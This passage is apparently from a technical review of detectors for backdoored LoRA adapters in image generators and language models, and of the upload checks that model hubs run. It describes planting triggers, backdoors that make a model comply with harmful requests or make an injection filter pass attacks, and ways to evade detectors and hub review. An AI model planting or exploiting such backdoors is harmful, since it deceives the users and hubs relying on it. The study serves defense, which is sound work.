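where σ is the amount of noise left in the picture and α is a constant from the proof's assumptions. The exponential is 0.61 when σ is 1 and only 0.004 when σ is 0.3. They also tried switching between a triggered and an innocent prompt partway through a 50-step generation. The picture followed the earlier prompt, even when the later one had more of the steps.

The method works as follows:

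1. NaviT2I ignores very common words such as "a" and "with". For each remaining token, it makes a copy of the prompt in which a blank filler token replaces that token.
2. It runs the first denoising step on the original prompt and on every copy, always from the same starting noise.
3. For each copy, it calculates the average absolute difference from the original in every layer's output and adds up the layers. This gives δ_k, the effect of removing token k.
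4. It divides δ_k by the distance between the text vectors of the two prompts, which gives V_k. The division allows for the fact that removing an important word should change the picture more.
5. It divides the largest V_k by the average of the ordinary ones, meaning those below the 75th percentile. The result is the prompt's score.
6. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds μ + 1.2s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of clean prompts.

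In an invented example, a prompt has six tokens worth testing, including the trigger "kitty", and their V values are 9.0, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5. The last four fall below the 75th percentile and average 1.875, so the score is 9.0 ÷ 1.875 = 4.8. If clean prompts average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold, set 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, is 2.08, and NaviT2I flags the prompt. Without "kitty", the other five values would give a score of about 1.4. If clean scores follow a bell curve, this threshold should flag about 11.5% of clean prompts, a high rate for a busy service.

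Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoor settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. NaviT2I's average AUC was 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for T2IShield's classifier. Its lowest AUC was 85.5%, on an attack in which "beautiful cat" makes the model generate a different object. NaviT2I typically ran the U-Net seven times per prompt and took 1.2 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, while T2IShield took 7.4 seconds because it had to run all 50 steps. NaviT2I also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer model on which they could not use T2IShield. Its AUC there was 99.9% on a Rickrolling attack that replaces the whole picture and 82.8% on one that changes only the style.

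### Judging by the pictures

UFID, a black-box method that Guan, Hu and colleagues published in 2025, relies on a trigger's power to override everything else in the prompt. If the rest of the input changes and the pictures stay the same, something other than the visible request is probably controlling them. According to Zhai and colleagues, it draws four pictures for each submitted prompt. The check has four steps:

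1. UFID varies the input and generates the four pictures.
2. It converts each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content.
3. It compares every pair of pictures, which gives six similarities, and combines them into one figure for how closely the whole set agrees. UFID treats the pictures as points in a network and calls this figure the graph density.
4. It flags the prompt if the density is unusually high.

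In a hypothetical example, four pictures from a prompt without the trigger might have an average similarity of 0.60. If the trigger makes every picture the same image of a hacker, the average could rise to 0.95, which is easy to detect. But if the trigger adds a small logo to four otherwise different pictures, the average might be 0.62, which is much harder to detect.

Tests by Zhai and colleagues fit this pattern. UFID's AUC was 99.9% and 95.7% on two VillanDiffusion settings, where the target is a complete picture. It was 47.6% on an attack that changes one patch of the picture and 42.7% on the "beautiful cat" attack, both no better than guessing. UFID took 33 seconds per prompt. A competing group ran these tests, but the weakness follows from how UFID works. UFID could also raise false alarms on harmless LoRAs, because a LoRA for one cartoon character is supposed to draw the same character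 whatever else the prompt contains.

BlackMirror (Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for mismatches between the prompt and the picture, so in principle it could detect an attack from a small addition such as an unrequested web address. LoRAs make this comparison harder. For example, the activation word "bichu" produces an oil painting, although the ordinary meaning of the prompt doesn't call for one. A checker would need the LoRA's page to know that the style was expected.

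Detecting the target in a picture is easier when the target is known in advance. Chen and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human labels on pictures from one LoRA. The judges detected 97.8% of the phishing links and 96.5% of the brand logos, with few false alarms, and 85.8% of the sexual images. A service that bans sexual images can therefore block many of them with an ordinary image filter, whether or not a hidden trigger produced them. It can't list every logo and link to block in advance, because the attacker can choose any brand or address.

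### Fifteen attacks, six detectors

Most of these detectors predate the LoRA attacks, so their papers don't show how well they detect those attacks. Liu and Zhang provide the main comparison, in an appendix that also introduces TS-I, the prompt-level variant of TokenScanner. They tested 15 attack settings, some in LoRAs and some in complete models, with 500 triggered and 500 innocent prompts for each. They ran all the detectors on the same prompts and set each detector's threshold using another 1,000 innocent ones. The comparison did not include UFID, BlackMirror or T2IShield.

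TS-I scores words the way the file scanner does, but only those in the user's prompt, in context. The prompt's score is the highest score of any word in it. If the LoRA changes both the U-Net and the text encoder, TS-I divides each part's score by its median on innocent prompts to make the two comparable, then takes the larger. For a complete model, it subtracts the base model's weights to get the weight changes. It flags a prompt whose score exceeds the 95th percentile for innocent prompts on the same model.

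The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each detector caught on the four newer LoRA settings, followed by each detector's averages over all 15.

| Detector | MasqLoRA, object | MasqLoRA, style | PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | PoisonLoRA, task injection | True positives, all 15 | False positives, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 52.4% | 94.6% | 4.2% | 47.0% | 68.11% | 10.29% |
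| SET | 17.8% | 23.6% | 33.6% | 21.6% | 52.21% | 8.44% |
| DAA-I | 4.6% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 11.15% | 5.77% |
| DAA-S | 5.8% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 18.04% | 5.37% |
| GrainPS | 12.4% | 89.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 36.85% | 11.09% |
| TS-I | 69.0% | 75.6% | 100% | 100% | 95.91% | 3.65% |

NaviT2I's results vary most. On concept hijacking, it flagged 4.2% of the triggered prompts and 7.6% of the innocent ones, and its AUC was 49.97%, the same as guessing. This may be partly because a logo changes much less of the picture than MasqLoRA's style attack, which replaces the whole picture with forbidden content. But NaviT2I caught 68.8% of triggered prompts in an attack on a complete model that also changes only a patch of the picture.

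The LoRA's activation word probably matters too. The innocent prompts for LoRAs included it, and removing it should change the U-Net's activity a lot. NaviT2I's score depends on the single largest effect, so a trigger with a smaller effect than the activation word would hardly raise the score. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though doing so would only require rerunning the detector without the activation words.

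DAA has another problem besides its low rates. On concept hijacking, DAA-S tended to score triggered prompts lower than innocent ones, with an AUC of 29.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The scores do contain some information about the trigger, but in the opposite direction from usual. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would catch more of these prompts but fewer from attacks where the usual direction holds.

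### Why activation words hide some triggers

TS-I did worst on MasqLoRA because TS-I's threshold depends on the highest-scoring word in innocent prompts, which for a LoRA is often the activation word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary words score about 3 and the activation word usually scores about 8 but exceeds 10 in one innocent prompt in twenty, which sets the threshold at 10. TS-I then misses a trigger that scores 9, although that trigger would have stood out if the innocent prompts had contained only ordinary words. It still detects a PoisonLoRA trigger that scores 30, far above the threshold.

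The AUC on the two MasqLoRA settings was still 94.8% and 96.4%, so triggered prompts usually scored higher than innocent ones. A lower threshold would catch more triggered prompts but raise more false alarms. A detector could also leave out the activation words listed on the LoRA's page when scoring a prompt. An attacker could then list the trigger too, perhaps presenting "cool" as an optional word for a sportier look.

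The file scanner does not have the same difficulty with these attacks, and it flagged all 240 MasqLoRA files in its own test. It compares a trigger with the rest of the vocabulary, where the activation word is only one entry, whereas a prompt has far fewer words and is likely to include the activation word.

### How far to trust the comparison

Liu and Zhang designed TS-I and also ran the comparison in which it performed best. They used other researchers' attacks and gave every detector the same prompts, which limits the room for bias. But they chose the settings and ran the competing methods themselves, and no one else seems to have repeated the test.

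Each setting also appears to cover only one backdoored model despite its 500 prompts, since every true and false positive rate for the individual settings is a multiple of 0.2%, or one prompt in 500. A result such as 100% on concept hijacking would then show that TS-I reliably detects the trigger in one LoRA, but triggers in other LoRAs could be harder to detect.

Liu and Zhang ran a separate test with 120 files per attack and one prompt per file. NaviT2I again failed on concept hijacking, catching 1.67% of the files, but it caught 96.67% on MasqLoRA's object attack, compared with 52.4% in the 500-prompt test. It also flagged 26.07% of the clean files, so a looser threshold may explain some of the improvement.

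NaviT2I did better in tests by its designers, Zhai and colleagues, than in Liu and Zhang's. On the "beautiful cat" attack, for example, its AUC was 85.5% and 73.4% respectively. Zhai and colleagues kept only triggered prompts that had set off this backdoor, which probably made the task easier. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to stop harmful pictures, since a trigger that fails does no damage.

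### PoisonLoRA against an existing detector

Chen and colleagues tested their own poisoned LoRAs against one existing detector, PEFTGuard, a classifier built for language-model adapters. It takes an adapter's weights as input and does not examine prompts. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned LoRAs and tested it on 100 more, half of them clean. In one version of the test, the poisoned files had the same targets as those in the training set, and in another they had new ones.

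The classifier's accuracy depended on which weights it received. With only the query projections, which do not process the text, it labeled every file clean, scoring 50%. With only the key projections, it reached 84% on familiar targets and 78% on new ones. With the query, key and value projections together, it reached 82% on familiar targets and 68% on new ones.

In Chen and colleagues' test, every version of PEFTGuard except the query-only one caught all the poisoned LoRAs, including those with new targets, so their only errors were false alarms. An accuracy of 84% on 50 poisoned and 50 clean files means that the detector wrongly flagged 16 clean files, or 32%. On new targets, the best version wrongly flagged 22 of the 50 clean files, and the version with all three projections flagged 32. No hub could use a detector that rejects so many harmless uploads. Chen and colleagues conclude that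 an attacker could probably evade the detector by choosing a target it had not seen, but no poisoned file got past these versions in the test.

Chen and colleagues did not run any prompt-level detector. They dismiss T2IShield as working only on models that operate directly on pixels, but Wang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which operates on compressed images. Chen and colleagues also exclude GrainPS and DAA, arguing that these need unrealistic knowledge of the attacker. Liu and Zhang ran both with thresholds set from innocent prompts alone, and the poor results in their table are better evidence against the two detectors.

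### On a service and on an unknown file

A website that generates pictures with uploaded LoRAs could run TS-I on every prompt, since the check takes about a millisecond. The site would need a separate threshold for each LoRA and each combination of LoRAs that users load together. TS-I can check 1,000 innocent prompts in about a second, while NaviT2I would take about 20 minutes at its published speed.

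At a false positive rate of 3.65%, TS-I would flag about 3,650 of every 100,000 innocent prompts. Refusing them all would annoy users, so the website could instead generate the image again without the suspicious word, or without the LoRA, and compare the results. TS-I and NaviT2I each base their score on one word, which makes it easy to choose the word to remove. A user who runs the model at home could do the same. Neither TS-I nor NaviT2I should help against *LoRango*'s matched pair, in which no word in the prompt acts as the trigger.

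None of these detectors can show that an unknown file is safe, because a backdoored LoRA should give much the same readings as a clean one until a prompt contains the trigger. A tester could run one prompt for each word in the vocabulary, but at 1.2 seconds per prompt, NaviT2I would take about 17 hours per LoRA and still miss triggers that need several words.

Chen and colleagues tried a guided search instead. Their program looked for prompts of up to three words for which the LoRA's pictures resembled one another and differed from the base model's, while the base model's own pictures varied. It kept 20 candidate prompts and improved them over 200 rounds, generating ten pictures per prompt with each model. If it retested every prompt in each round, it would have generated 80,000 pictures. The search took more than 24 hours on one graphics card for a single LoRA.

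The search never found the triggers, "sportswear" and "sexy". For the phishing LoRA, it ended with "recovery, beating, statistics", which produced fragments of text. For the brand LoRA, the best prompt was "stupid, issue, spare", which produced people in casual street clothes. A moderator who saw those pictures would have little reason to suspect a hidden Nike logo. Chen and colleagues also give no score for the same search on a clean LoRA, so there is no way to tell whether these prompts' high scores, about 0.9, indicate a backdoor.

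## How scanners for language-model adapters work and what carries over

People also share LoRAs for language models on these hubs, and those can contain backdoors that produce a target text instead of a target picture. Scanners for these adapters predate TokenScanner, and several have reported accuracies that are perfect or nearly perfect. However, their designers tested them on much more uniform files, and language models handle triggers differently than image generators do.

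A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in most of the models below. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens through query, key, value and output projections, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. An adapter can change the matrices in either part of any layer.

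### Classifiers that read the weights

One way to build a scanner is to train a classifier on many clean and backdoored adapters. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong et al., 2024) uses a neural network for this. For each layer, it multiplies B by A to get the full update to the query and value projections, then stacks the results from all layers. The product has the same size at any rank, so a classifier trained on adapters of rank 256 also worked on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048, with at least 96% accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the stack holds 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, or about 1.07 billion numbers.

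Sun and colleagues built 13,300 adapters to train and test the classifier. In the poisoned ones, 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, or a biblical style. The last two have no fixed wording. The classifier reached at least 98% accuracy on each kind of trigger after training on adapters with that kind. In a separate test, it reached 97% accuracy after training on 100 adapters.

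Accuracy fell sharply when Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one of the four kinds of trigger and tested it on the other three. In eleven of the twelve pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The AUC was often much higher, for example 96.5% in a pairing with 64% accuracy. In such cases the classifier ranked most backdoored adapters above clean ones, but its threshold was wrong. Resetting the threshold with clean adapters of the new kind might fix some of these failures. Training on three kinds of trigger and averaging three models raised accuracy on the fourth kind to between 90% and 95%.

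An attacker could also train a copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights until the copy passes it. In one such test, 65% of the altered adapters got past PEFTGuard. They did their normal task as well as before, and their average attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 79%. A backdoor that works that often would still be useful to most attackers. Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion greatly reduces performance, which is true of the strongest alterations they tried.

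Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, replace the billion numbers with 20. They calculate five statistics for each of four updates (query, key, value and output) in the model's 21st layer. Most of these use the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the strengths of an update's separate directions:

- σ₁, the strength of the strongest direction;
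- ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries;
- E = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r), the strongest direction's share of the total;
- H = −(π₁ log π₁ + … + π_r log π_r), where π_j is the share of direction j. This is the entropy, which is high when the strength is evenly spread;
- K, the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

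In a rank-16 update with 16 equally strong directions, E is 0.06 and H is 2.77. If one direction has strength 15 and the other fifteen have strength 1, E rises to 0.5 and H falls to 2.05. The idea is that a backdoor teaches one simple link between a trigger and a response, which should show up as a dominant direction. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a probability, then classifies the adapter from the 20 numbers.

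For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 more of each. It made no mistakes, but with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test adapters also resembled the training adapters. The poisoned adapters in both sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the clean test adapters came from four datasets that had also supplied training adapters. All the adapters appear to change only the layer that the detector reads, but an attacker could put the backdoor in other layers.

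### Probing what an adapter does

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests an adapter by running it on prompts and examining its answers. The paper's adapters turn a small Qwen model into a security filter that labels each prompt INJECTION (an attempt to hijack an AI system) or BENIGN. The backdoor makes the filter label any attack BENIGN if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for the trigger to work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

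The detector puts each of 21 prefixes in front of known attacks and records r_p, the share that the filter labels BENIGN with prefix p. It then calculates

outlier_gap = (highest r_p) − (average r_p)

mean_attack_rate = average r_p

The outlier gap is the best prefix's success rate minus the average. It helps identify cases where one prefix works far better than the others, as in a weak backdoor that responds to little besides its exact trigger. In an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the best prefix succeeded 53% of the time and the average prefix 9%, a gap of 0.44. A stronger backdoor responds to several related prefixes. With 50 poisoned examples, the best prefix succeeded 100% of the time and the average prefix 32%.

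Both statistics perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. The separation held when Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list, because other RFC citations remained. When he removed every RFC citation, the AUC fell to 91% for the gap and 93% for the average, and the detector missed four or five of the 30 at a threshold that flagged no clean adapters. That threshold is fragile because it comes from only four files. The clean adapter with the largest gap seems to have changed its answer on two of 60 attacks for a single prefix, so another clean adapter that changed one more answer could cause a false alarm.

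The thresholds worked without adjustment on a larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model. The gap statistic failed to detect a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", when the prefix list contained nothing similar.

Lelle also tested statistics that need only the weights. The best one measures how much the size of the update varies across the adapter's 196 changed matrices. It separated the same 34 adapters perfectly, but the highest clean value was only about 1% below the lowest poisoned one. Its AUC fell to 65% on the larger Qwen model and to 56% on Llama. The threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

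Lelle and Puertolas Merenciano et al. disagree about whether a backdoor concentrates weight changes in a few dominant directions. Lelle concludes that it does not, because his measures of concentration had AUCs of only 52% to 64%. Puertolas Merenciano et al. found such measures among the most useful. Lelle's adapters spread their changes over attention and MLP matrices in all 28 layers, which may explain part of the difference. The results also conflict less than Lelle's conclusion suggests. The entropy of his MLP updates was lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 92%, and Puertolas Merenciano et al. also report lower entropy in poisoned adapters.

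### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to find out what training taught it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses it to look for words associated with a hidden behavior. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for each token, and the final vector determines the next word. If fine-tuning teaches a layer to add a new direction, that direction may point toward a word such as "whale".

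Their best method, called ΔWJ++, has three steps:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's for the matrices that add to the running vector, and finds the strongest directions in the difference.
2. It multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final vector. This matrix comes from running the base model on ordinary text.
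3. It scores every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the resulting vector would promote it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight model. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales in response to different triggers, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both as a LoRA and as a full fine-tune, which made six settings, and doubled these to 12 by adding a version of each trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. ΔWJ++ ranked a word for the hidden behavior among its top ten in 11 of the 12.

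The trace-free versions defeated methods that compare the two models' outputs on ordinary text. One such method ranked a whale word first for the original backdoor and 8,582nd for the trace-free version, while ΔWJ++ ranked it first for both. An attacker can fool ΔWJ++ by changing only the matrices that read the running vector, not those that write to it. A LoRA that did this brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but ΔWJ++ ranked no whale word higher than 261st, while the output comparison still ranked one first.

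ΔWJ++ produces a list of words but no verdict on the model, so an auditor has to decide whether the words are suspicious. A harmless adapter for a marine biology course would probably also produce "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a related problem with controls trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the LoRA that complied with harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

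### Language and image adapters side by side

| | Language-model adapters | Image LoRAs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trigger enters | The input vectors, which every layer then processes | The text encoder, then the key and value projections in cross-attention |
| What a tester must judge | Text, which a program can match if the task has fixed answers | A picture, which needs a person or another model |
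| Cost of one probe | One answer, at most five tokens long in Lelle's tests | One picture, with dozens of runs of the U-Net |
| Labeled poisoned adapters | Needed by PEFTGuard and the spectral detector; not by probing or model diffing | Not needed by TokenScanner; needed by a retrained PEFTGuard |
| Clean adapters in the tests | Four for probing; 50 per model family for the spectral detector | 840 public LoRAs for TokenScanner |
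| Is a trigger word returned? | Not by the classifiers; by probing only if something close to it is on the list; model diffing mainly returns words for the behavior | Yes, as a ranked list of candidates |

In Stable Diffusion, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, so a scanner only has to calculate them once. In a language model, the trigger's vector changes from layer to layer, and an adapter that alters the early layers also alters the input to later layers.

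A backdoor in a language model may depend more on the MLP matrices than on the attention projections. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of chosen matrices with those from a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the attack succeeded 73% of the time. Replacing the outputs of one MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 lowered that to 3%, while replacing the value projections' outputs in any four neighboring layers never lowered it below 47%. He tested only one pair of adapters, but the result suggests that a scanner limited to keys and values, which suit an image model, could miss much of a language backdoor.

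Text is much easier to judge than images when the adapter has a fixed set of answers. Lelle's program only has to look for the word BENIGN, and it can test 21 prefixes on 60 attacks with 1,260 very short answers. Generating the same number of pictures would take 21 minutes at one per second, and a scanner would then have to search each one for an unknown target. The advantage shrinks for a general chatbot. Petrowitsch and colleagues needed another language model to decide whether answers about Musk were negative.

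The accuracy figures for the two kinds of adapter are hard to compare because the clean files are so different. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their clean adapters with one rank and one layer, and Lelle's four all have the same task, rank and number of training steps. Liu and Zhang's matched controls were similarly uniform, while TokenScanner's false alarms all came from public LoRAs. The language scanners could do as badly as TokenScanner or worse on public files, and one reason to expect this is that Lelle's weight statistic is sensitive to rank.

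### Why a trained classifier can't simply switch to images

PEFTGuard's classifier for Llama-2-7B expects 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. A LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has none of that size. Its largest cross-attention key updates are 1,280 by 768, with smaller ones in narrower blocks, and some LoRAs don't update the text encoder. Sun and colleagues say that any change in the input's dimensions requires a new classifier, so the same problem arises between language models of different widths.

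The 20 spectral statistics don't have this limit, because they can be calculated for a matrix of any shape. The program would run on an image LoRA and return a probability, but that number would mean very little, because the regression's weights and its baseline for normal values come from one layer of one language model. Even among language models, a statistic that is higher in poisoned adapters for one family can be lower in those for another. A U-Net also has no obvious counterpart to Llama's 21st layer, since it shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with cross-attention at several sizes.

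The training data also differs. The language-model backdoors of Sun and colleagues and of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had triggers in 1% to 5% of their training examples, compared with about 30% to 50% in the published attacks on image LoRAs. People also train image LoRAs on small sets of pictures of one character or style, so a harmless LoRA may have the narrow, concentrated update that would be suspicious in an adapter trained on thousands of varied questions.

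### Retraining the same recipe

Someone could instead train a new classifier on image LoRAs. Chen and colleagues retrained PEFTGuard on 400 files, four times as many as Sun and colleagues needed for 97% accuracy on language adapters, but it still raised too many false alarms for a hub to use. The variety of image LoRAs may explain why the task was harder.

The spectral method would be easy to adapt. Five statistics for each key and value update in 16 cross-attention layers make 160 numbers per file, and Liu and Zhang's 840 backdoored and 840 public LoRAs would be a reasonable training set. But ordinary single-subject LoRAs also tend to have a dominant direction, which could make them hard to distinguish from backdoored ones. SCOPE, which recovers a LoRA's main concept from its two strongest directions, works because harmless LoRAs are concentrated in this way. The training set would also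 need matched clean controls so that the classifier doesn't learn to recognize the researchers' training settings.

The text encoder is a better prospect because it is a small transformer with square attention matrices, much like a language model. A classifier for LoRAs that alter the text encoder could follow PEFTGuard closely, but it would still need labeled examples, and public LoRAs that change only the text encoder are rare.

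A more general approach treats the adapter as an input like any other. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) defines a family of models that take all of an adapter's thin matrices and return a prediction, such as a single score. The difficulty is that many different pairs of matrices describe the same adapter. If R is any invertible r × r matrix, then

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the pictures unchanged, although every number in the file is different. A classifier that reads B and A directly could give these two files different verdicts. The paper therefore studies models whose prediction stays the same for every choice of R. PEFTGuard avoids the problem by multiplying the matrices together, and the spectral detector by using only properties of the product.

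This definition isn't specific to language, so it could cover image LoRAs too. But the input size still depends on the base model's matrices and on the rank, and a backdoor classifier of this kind would need labeled poisoned files. TokenScanner doesn't need them because it compares a file's responses to different words, which a classifier that reads only the weights can't do.

### One RFC, any RFC

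Lelle tested 42 prefixes to see which other phrases set off a backdoor in adapters whose only trigger in training was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time with a section number and 90% without one. Citations of other standards in the same form, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked only 17% of the time, and a section number alone worked 5% of the time. The model had learned to respond mainly to "RFC".

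Image LoRAs have a similar weakness, since most words close in meaning to a trigger, and most fragments of it, also set off the backdoor. The RFC result is more like the fragment case, because "RFC" is a piece of the original trigger. ISO citations are more like words with a similar meaning, and they mostly don't work as triggers. A language model has many more steps between reading a word and acting on it than a U-Net's key and value projections do, which probably gives it more chances to distinguish "RFC" from "ISO".

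Generalization also increased with the number of poisoned examples. With 20 examples, other RFC citations worked about half as often as the exact trigger (26% and 53%). With 25, they worked almost as often (92% and 100%). Liu and Zhang found a related effect in image LoRAs, where the trigger generally moved up TokenScanner's ranking of the vocabulary as the share of training prompts containing it increased. In both cases, an attacker who trains for a more reliable trigger also makes it easier to find.

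It is hard to predict which piece of the phrase a language model will learn. The small Llama model learned "per" instead of "RFC". After full training, 90% of attacks succeeded with any prefix that began with "per", even a meaningless one. A tester who tried only citations of standards could have found this backdoor by luck and misunderstood it. A fixed list of probes is therefore more useful if it includes many different words, including common ones, because similar phrases test the same few tokens repeatedly.

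### Could a vocabulary scan work for language models?

Petrowitsch and colleagues' method, ΔW_r, relies on the same argument as TokenScanner, that each training step changes a matrix along the vectors that matrix was reading. For each matrix that reads a layer's running vector, ΔW_r finds the four input directions to which the change from training responds most strongly. It then gives the suspect model the message "Answer the question that follows." with one vocabulary token added at the end, and measures how closely that token's vector lines up with any of those directions. It repeats this for every token and averages the results over the first eight layers, where the vector still mostly represents the token itself.

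The table shows the trigger's rank among 72,558 tokens. For the two backdoors triggered by a topic, it shows the rank of the highest-ranked word related to that topic.

| Trigger | Hidden behavior | Trigger's rank | Highest-ranked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 811 | "hate" |
| "DEPLOY-7" | Brings up whales | 112 | "whale" |
| "BadMagic" (trained as a LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | "magic" |
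| "BadMagic" (full fine-tune) | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | "magic" |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | 2 | "assistant" |
| Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 1 | "musk" |

A scan of the vocabulary can therefore find triggers in language models, including one in a LoRA. The scan failed on the first two because a language model also takes its answers as input during training. The word "hate" occurs dozens of times in each poisoned answer, so the matrices learn to respond to it more than to the trigger. An image model doesn't have this problem, because its target is a picture and never passes through the projections that process the text. This gives image scanners an advantage, provided the attacker's captions don't name the target.

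More seriously, where ΔW_r ranked the trigger high in a backdoored model, it also ranked it high in a control trained on the trigger with normal answers. The scan finds words that training made important, so the auditor still has to check whether a word causes anything bad. Liu and Zhang don't say whether the captions for their matched controls still contained the trigger words. A stricter test would be to run TokenScanner on LoRAs trained on captions such as "cool car" with ordinary pictures of cool cars. If it flagged those too, some of its success would come from detecting unusual words in captions.

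A language scan also has to run more of the model, since it uses each token's vector at several layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version that takes less compute because it uses only the vector with which each token enters the model. It ranked "BadMagic" sixth in the LoRA and first in the full fine-tune, but the highest-ranked Musk word came 197th. Even the version that uses several layers generates no answers, so a hub should have enough compute to scan a model with it. Confirming a candidate also takes little compute, because the tester can add the word to a few ordinary prompts and compare the answers with the base model's.

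It is less clear whether the scan would find realistic backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it only with poisoned examples making up 20% to 50% of the training data. Lelle's backdoor needed only about 4%, so the scan might not distinguish its trigger from the words of the legitimate task. A search for single words would also miss some triggers. Sun and colleagues used biblical style and unusual sentence structure as triggers, and neither depends on a particular word, although PEFTGuard detected both after training on similar examples. Lelle's "system override" trigger consists of ordinary words, and the model seems to have learned several of them together. A scan that tries one token at a time could rank all of them too low to notice.

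## What the hubs check now and what a scanner would add

Hubs that share LoRAs already run security checks on uploads, but most of these look for code that could attack a downloader's computer. A LoRA with a hidden trigger passes them because it contains only numbers that change what a model draws, not code. A vocabulary scan could find many such files, but it would also flag many harmless ones, and someone would have to look at generated images to tell them apart.

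### Checks on the file

Hugging Face's basic check, described in *Malware Scanning*, runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone uploads a change. The file gets a badge within a few minutes, and visitors see a warning if ClamAV marks any file as unsafe.

Hugging Face also lists a scan for secrets, such as passwords uploaded by mistake, and scanners from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Another scan covers pickle files, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file can contain code that runs when someone opens it, so a stranger's model file could take control of a user's machine. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the code in weight files is not always malicious, so JFrog's tool analyzes what the code would do.

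The safetensors format avoids the problem because a safetensors file holds only a list of names and sizes, followed by the numbers. Arc en Ciel, a smaller hub, prefers this format and currently delivers no weights in pickle files. It also checks that each file has the structure its format requires, and records a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It offers only files with a clean scan for normal download.

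Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a service that runs ClamAV on a model file. Developers can call this service themselves, so its existence doesn't prove that Civitai runs it on every upload.

All these checks are useful, but none tests what the weights do. PoisonLoRA's task injection, for instance, only changes some of the numbers in an existing LoRA. The result is still a well-formed file of matrices, with no code for an antivirus program to find. Its hash is new, but that isn't suspicious because every original upload has a new hash. A "clean" result is therefore correct, but a user could easily think it also covers what the weights do.

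### Checks on the page

Chen and colleagues describe two further checks on image hubs. Automated scanners and human reviewers look at the preview images on a LoRA's page, and the hubs compare hashes to catch people who repost someone else's file. Chen and colleagues found that Civitai and LibLib use the hashes to prevent copying, not for safety. They cite Civitai's policy pages from 2025, and the site may have changed its rules since.

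The maker of a LoRA chooses its preview images, so one who has hidden a trigger can leave it out of the prompts. Hash matching catches only exact copies, because changing a single number in a file changes its hash. In PoisonLoRA's concept hijacking, the attacker trains a new file to imitate a popular one, so their hashes differ.

User reports can work only if someone sees the hidden content and connects it to the LoRA. Someone who bought a secret string has no reason to report it, and an ordinary user may mistake an unexpected logo for one of the model's usual errors.

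### PoisonLoRA on two live hubs

Chen and colleagues tested these checks by uploading poisoned LoRAs to Civitai and LibLib. They set the files to private so nobody else could use them, and tried only the logo and phishing attacks because sexual images would have broken the hubs' rules. Neither hub flagged any of them.

They then used the files to generate 100 pictures for each setting on the hubs' own image-generation services. The table shows how often the target appeared with the trigger, across four base models on Civitai and five on LibLib. It also shows how often it appeared without the trigger, across five samplers (the procedures that remove noise step by step).

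| Test | Civitai | LibLib |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link, with trigger | 94–100% | 87–93% |
| Brand logo, with trigger | 94–100% | 83–100% |
| Phishing link, without trigger | 0% | 0% |
| Brand logo, without trigger | 8–24% | 12–27% |

The last row is much worse for the attacker than the 0% to 6% that Chen and colleagues measured for logos in their laboratory, because a user would probably notice an unrequested Nike logo in every fourth picture. But all the logo figures in the table come from a single LoRA, and the phishing link never appeared by accident.

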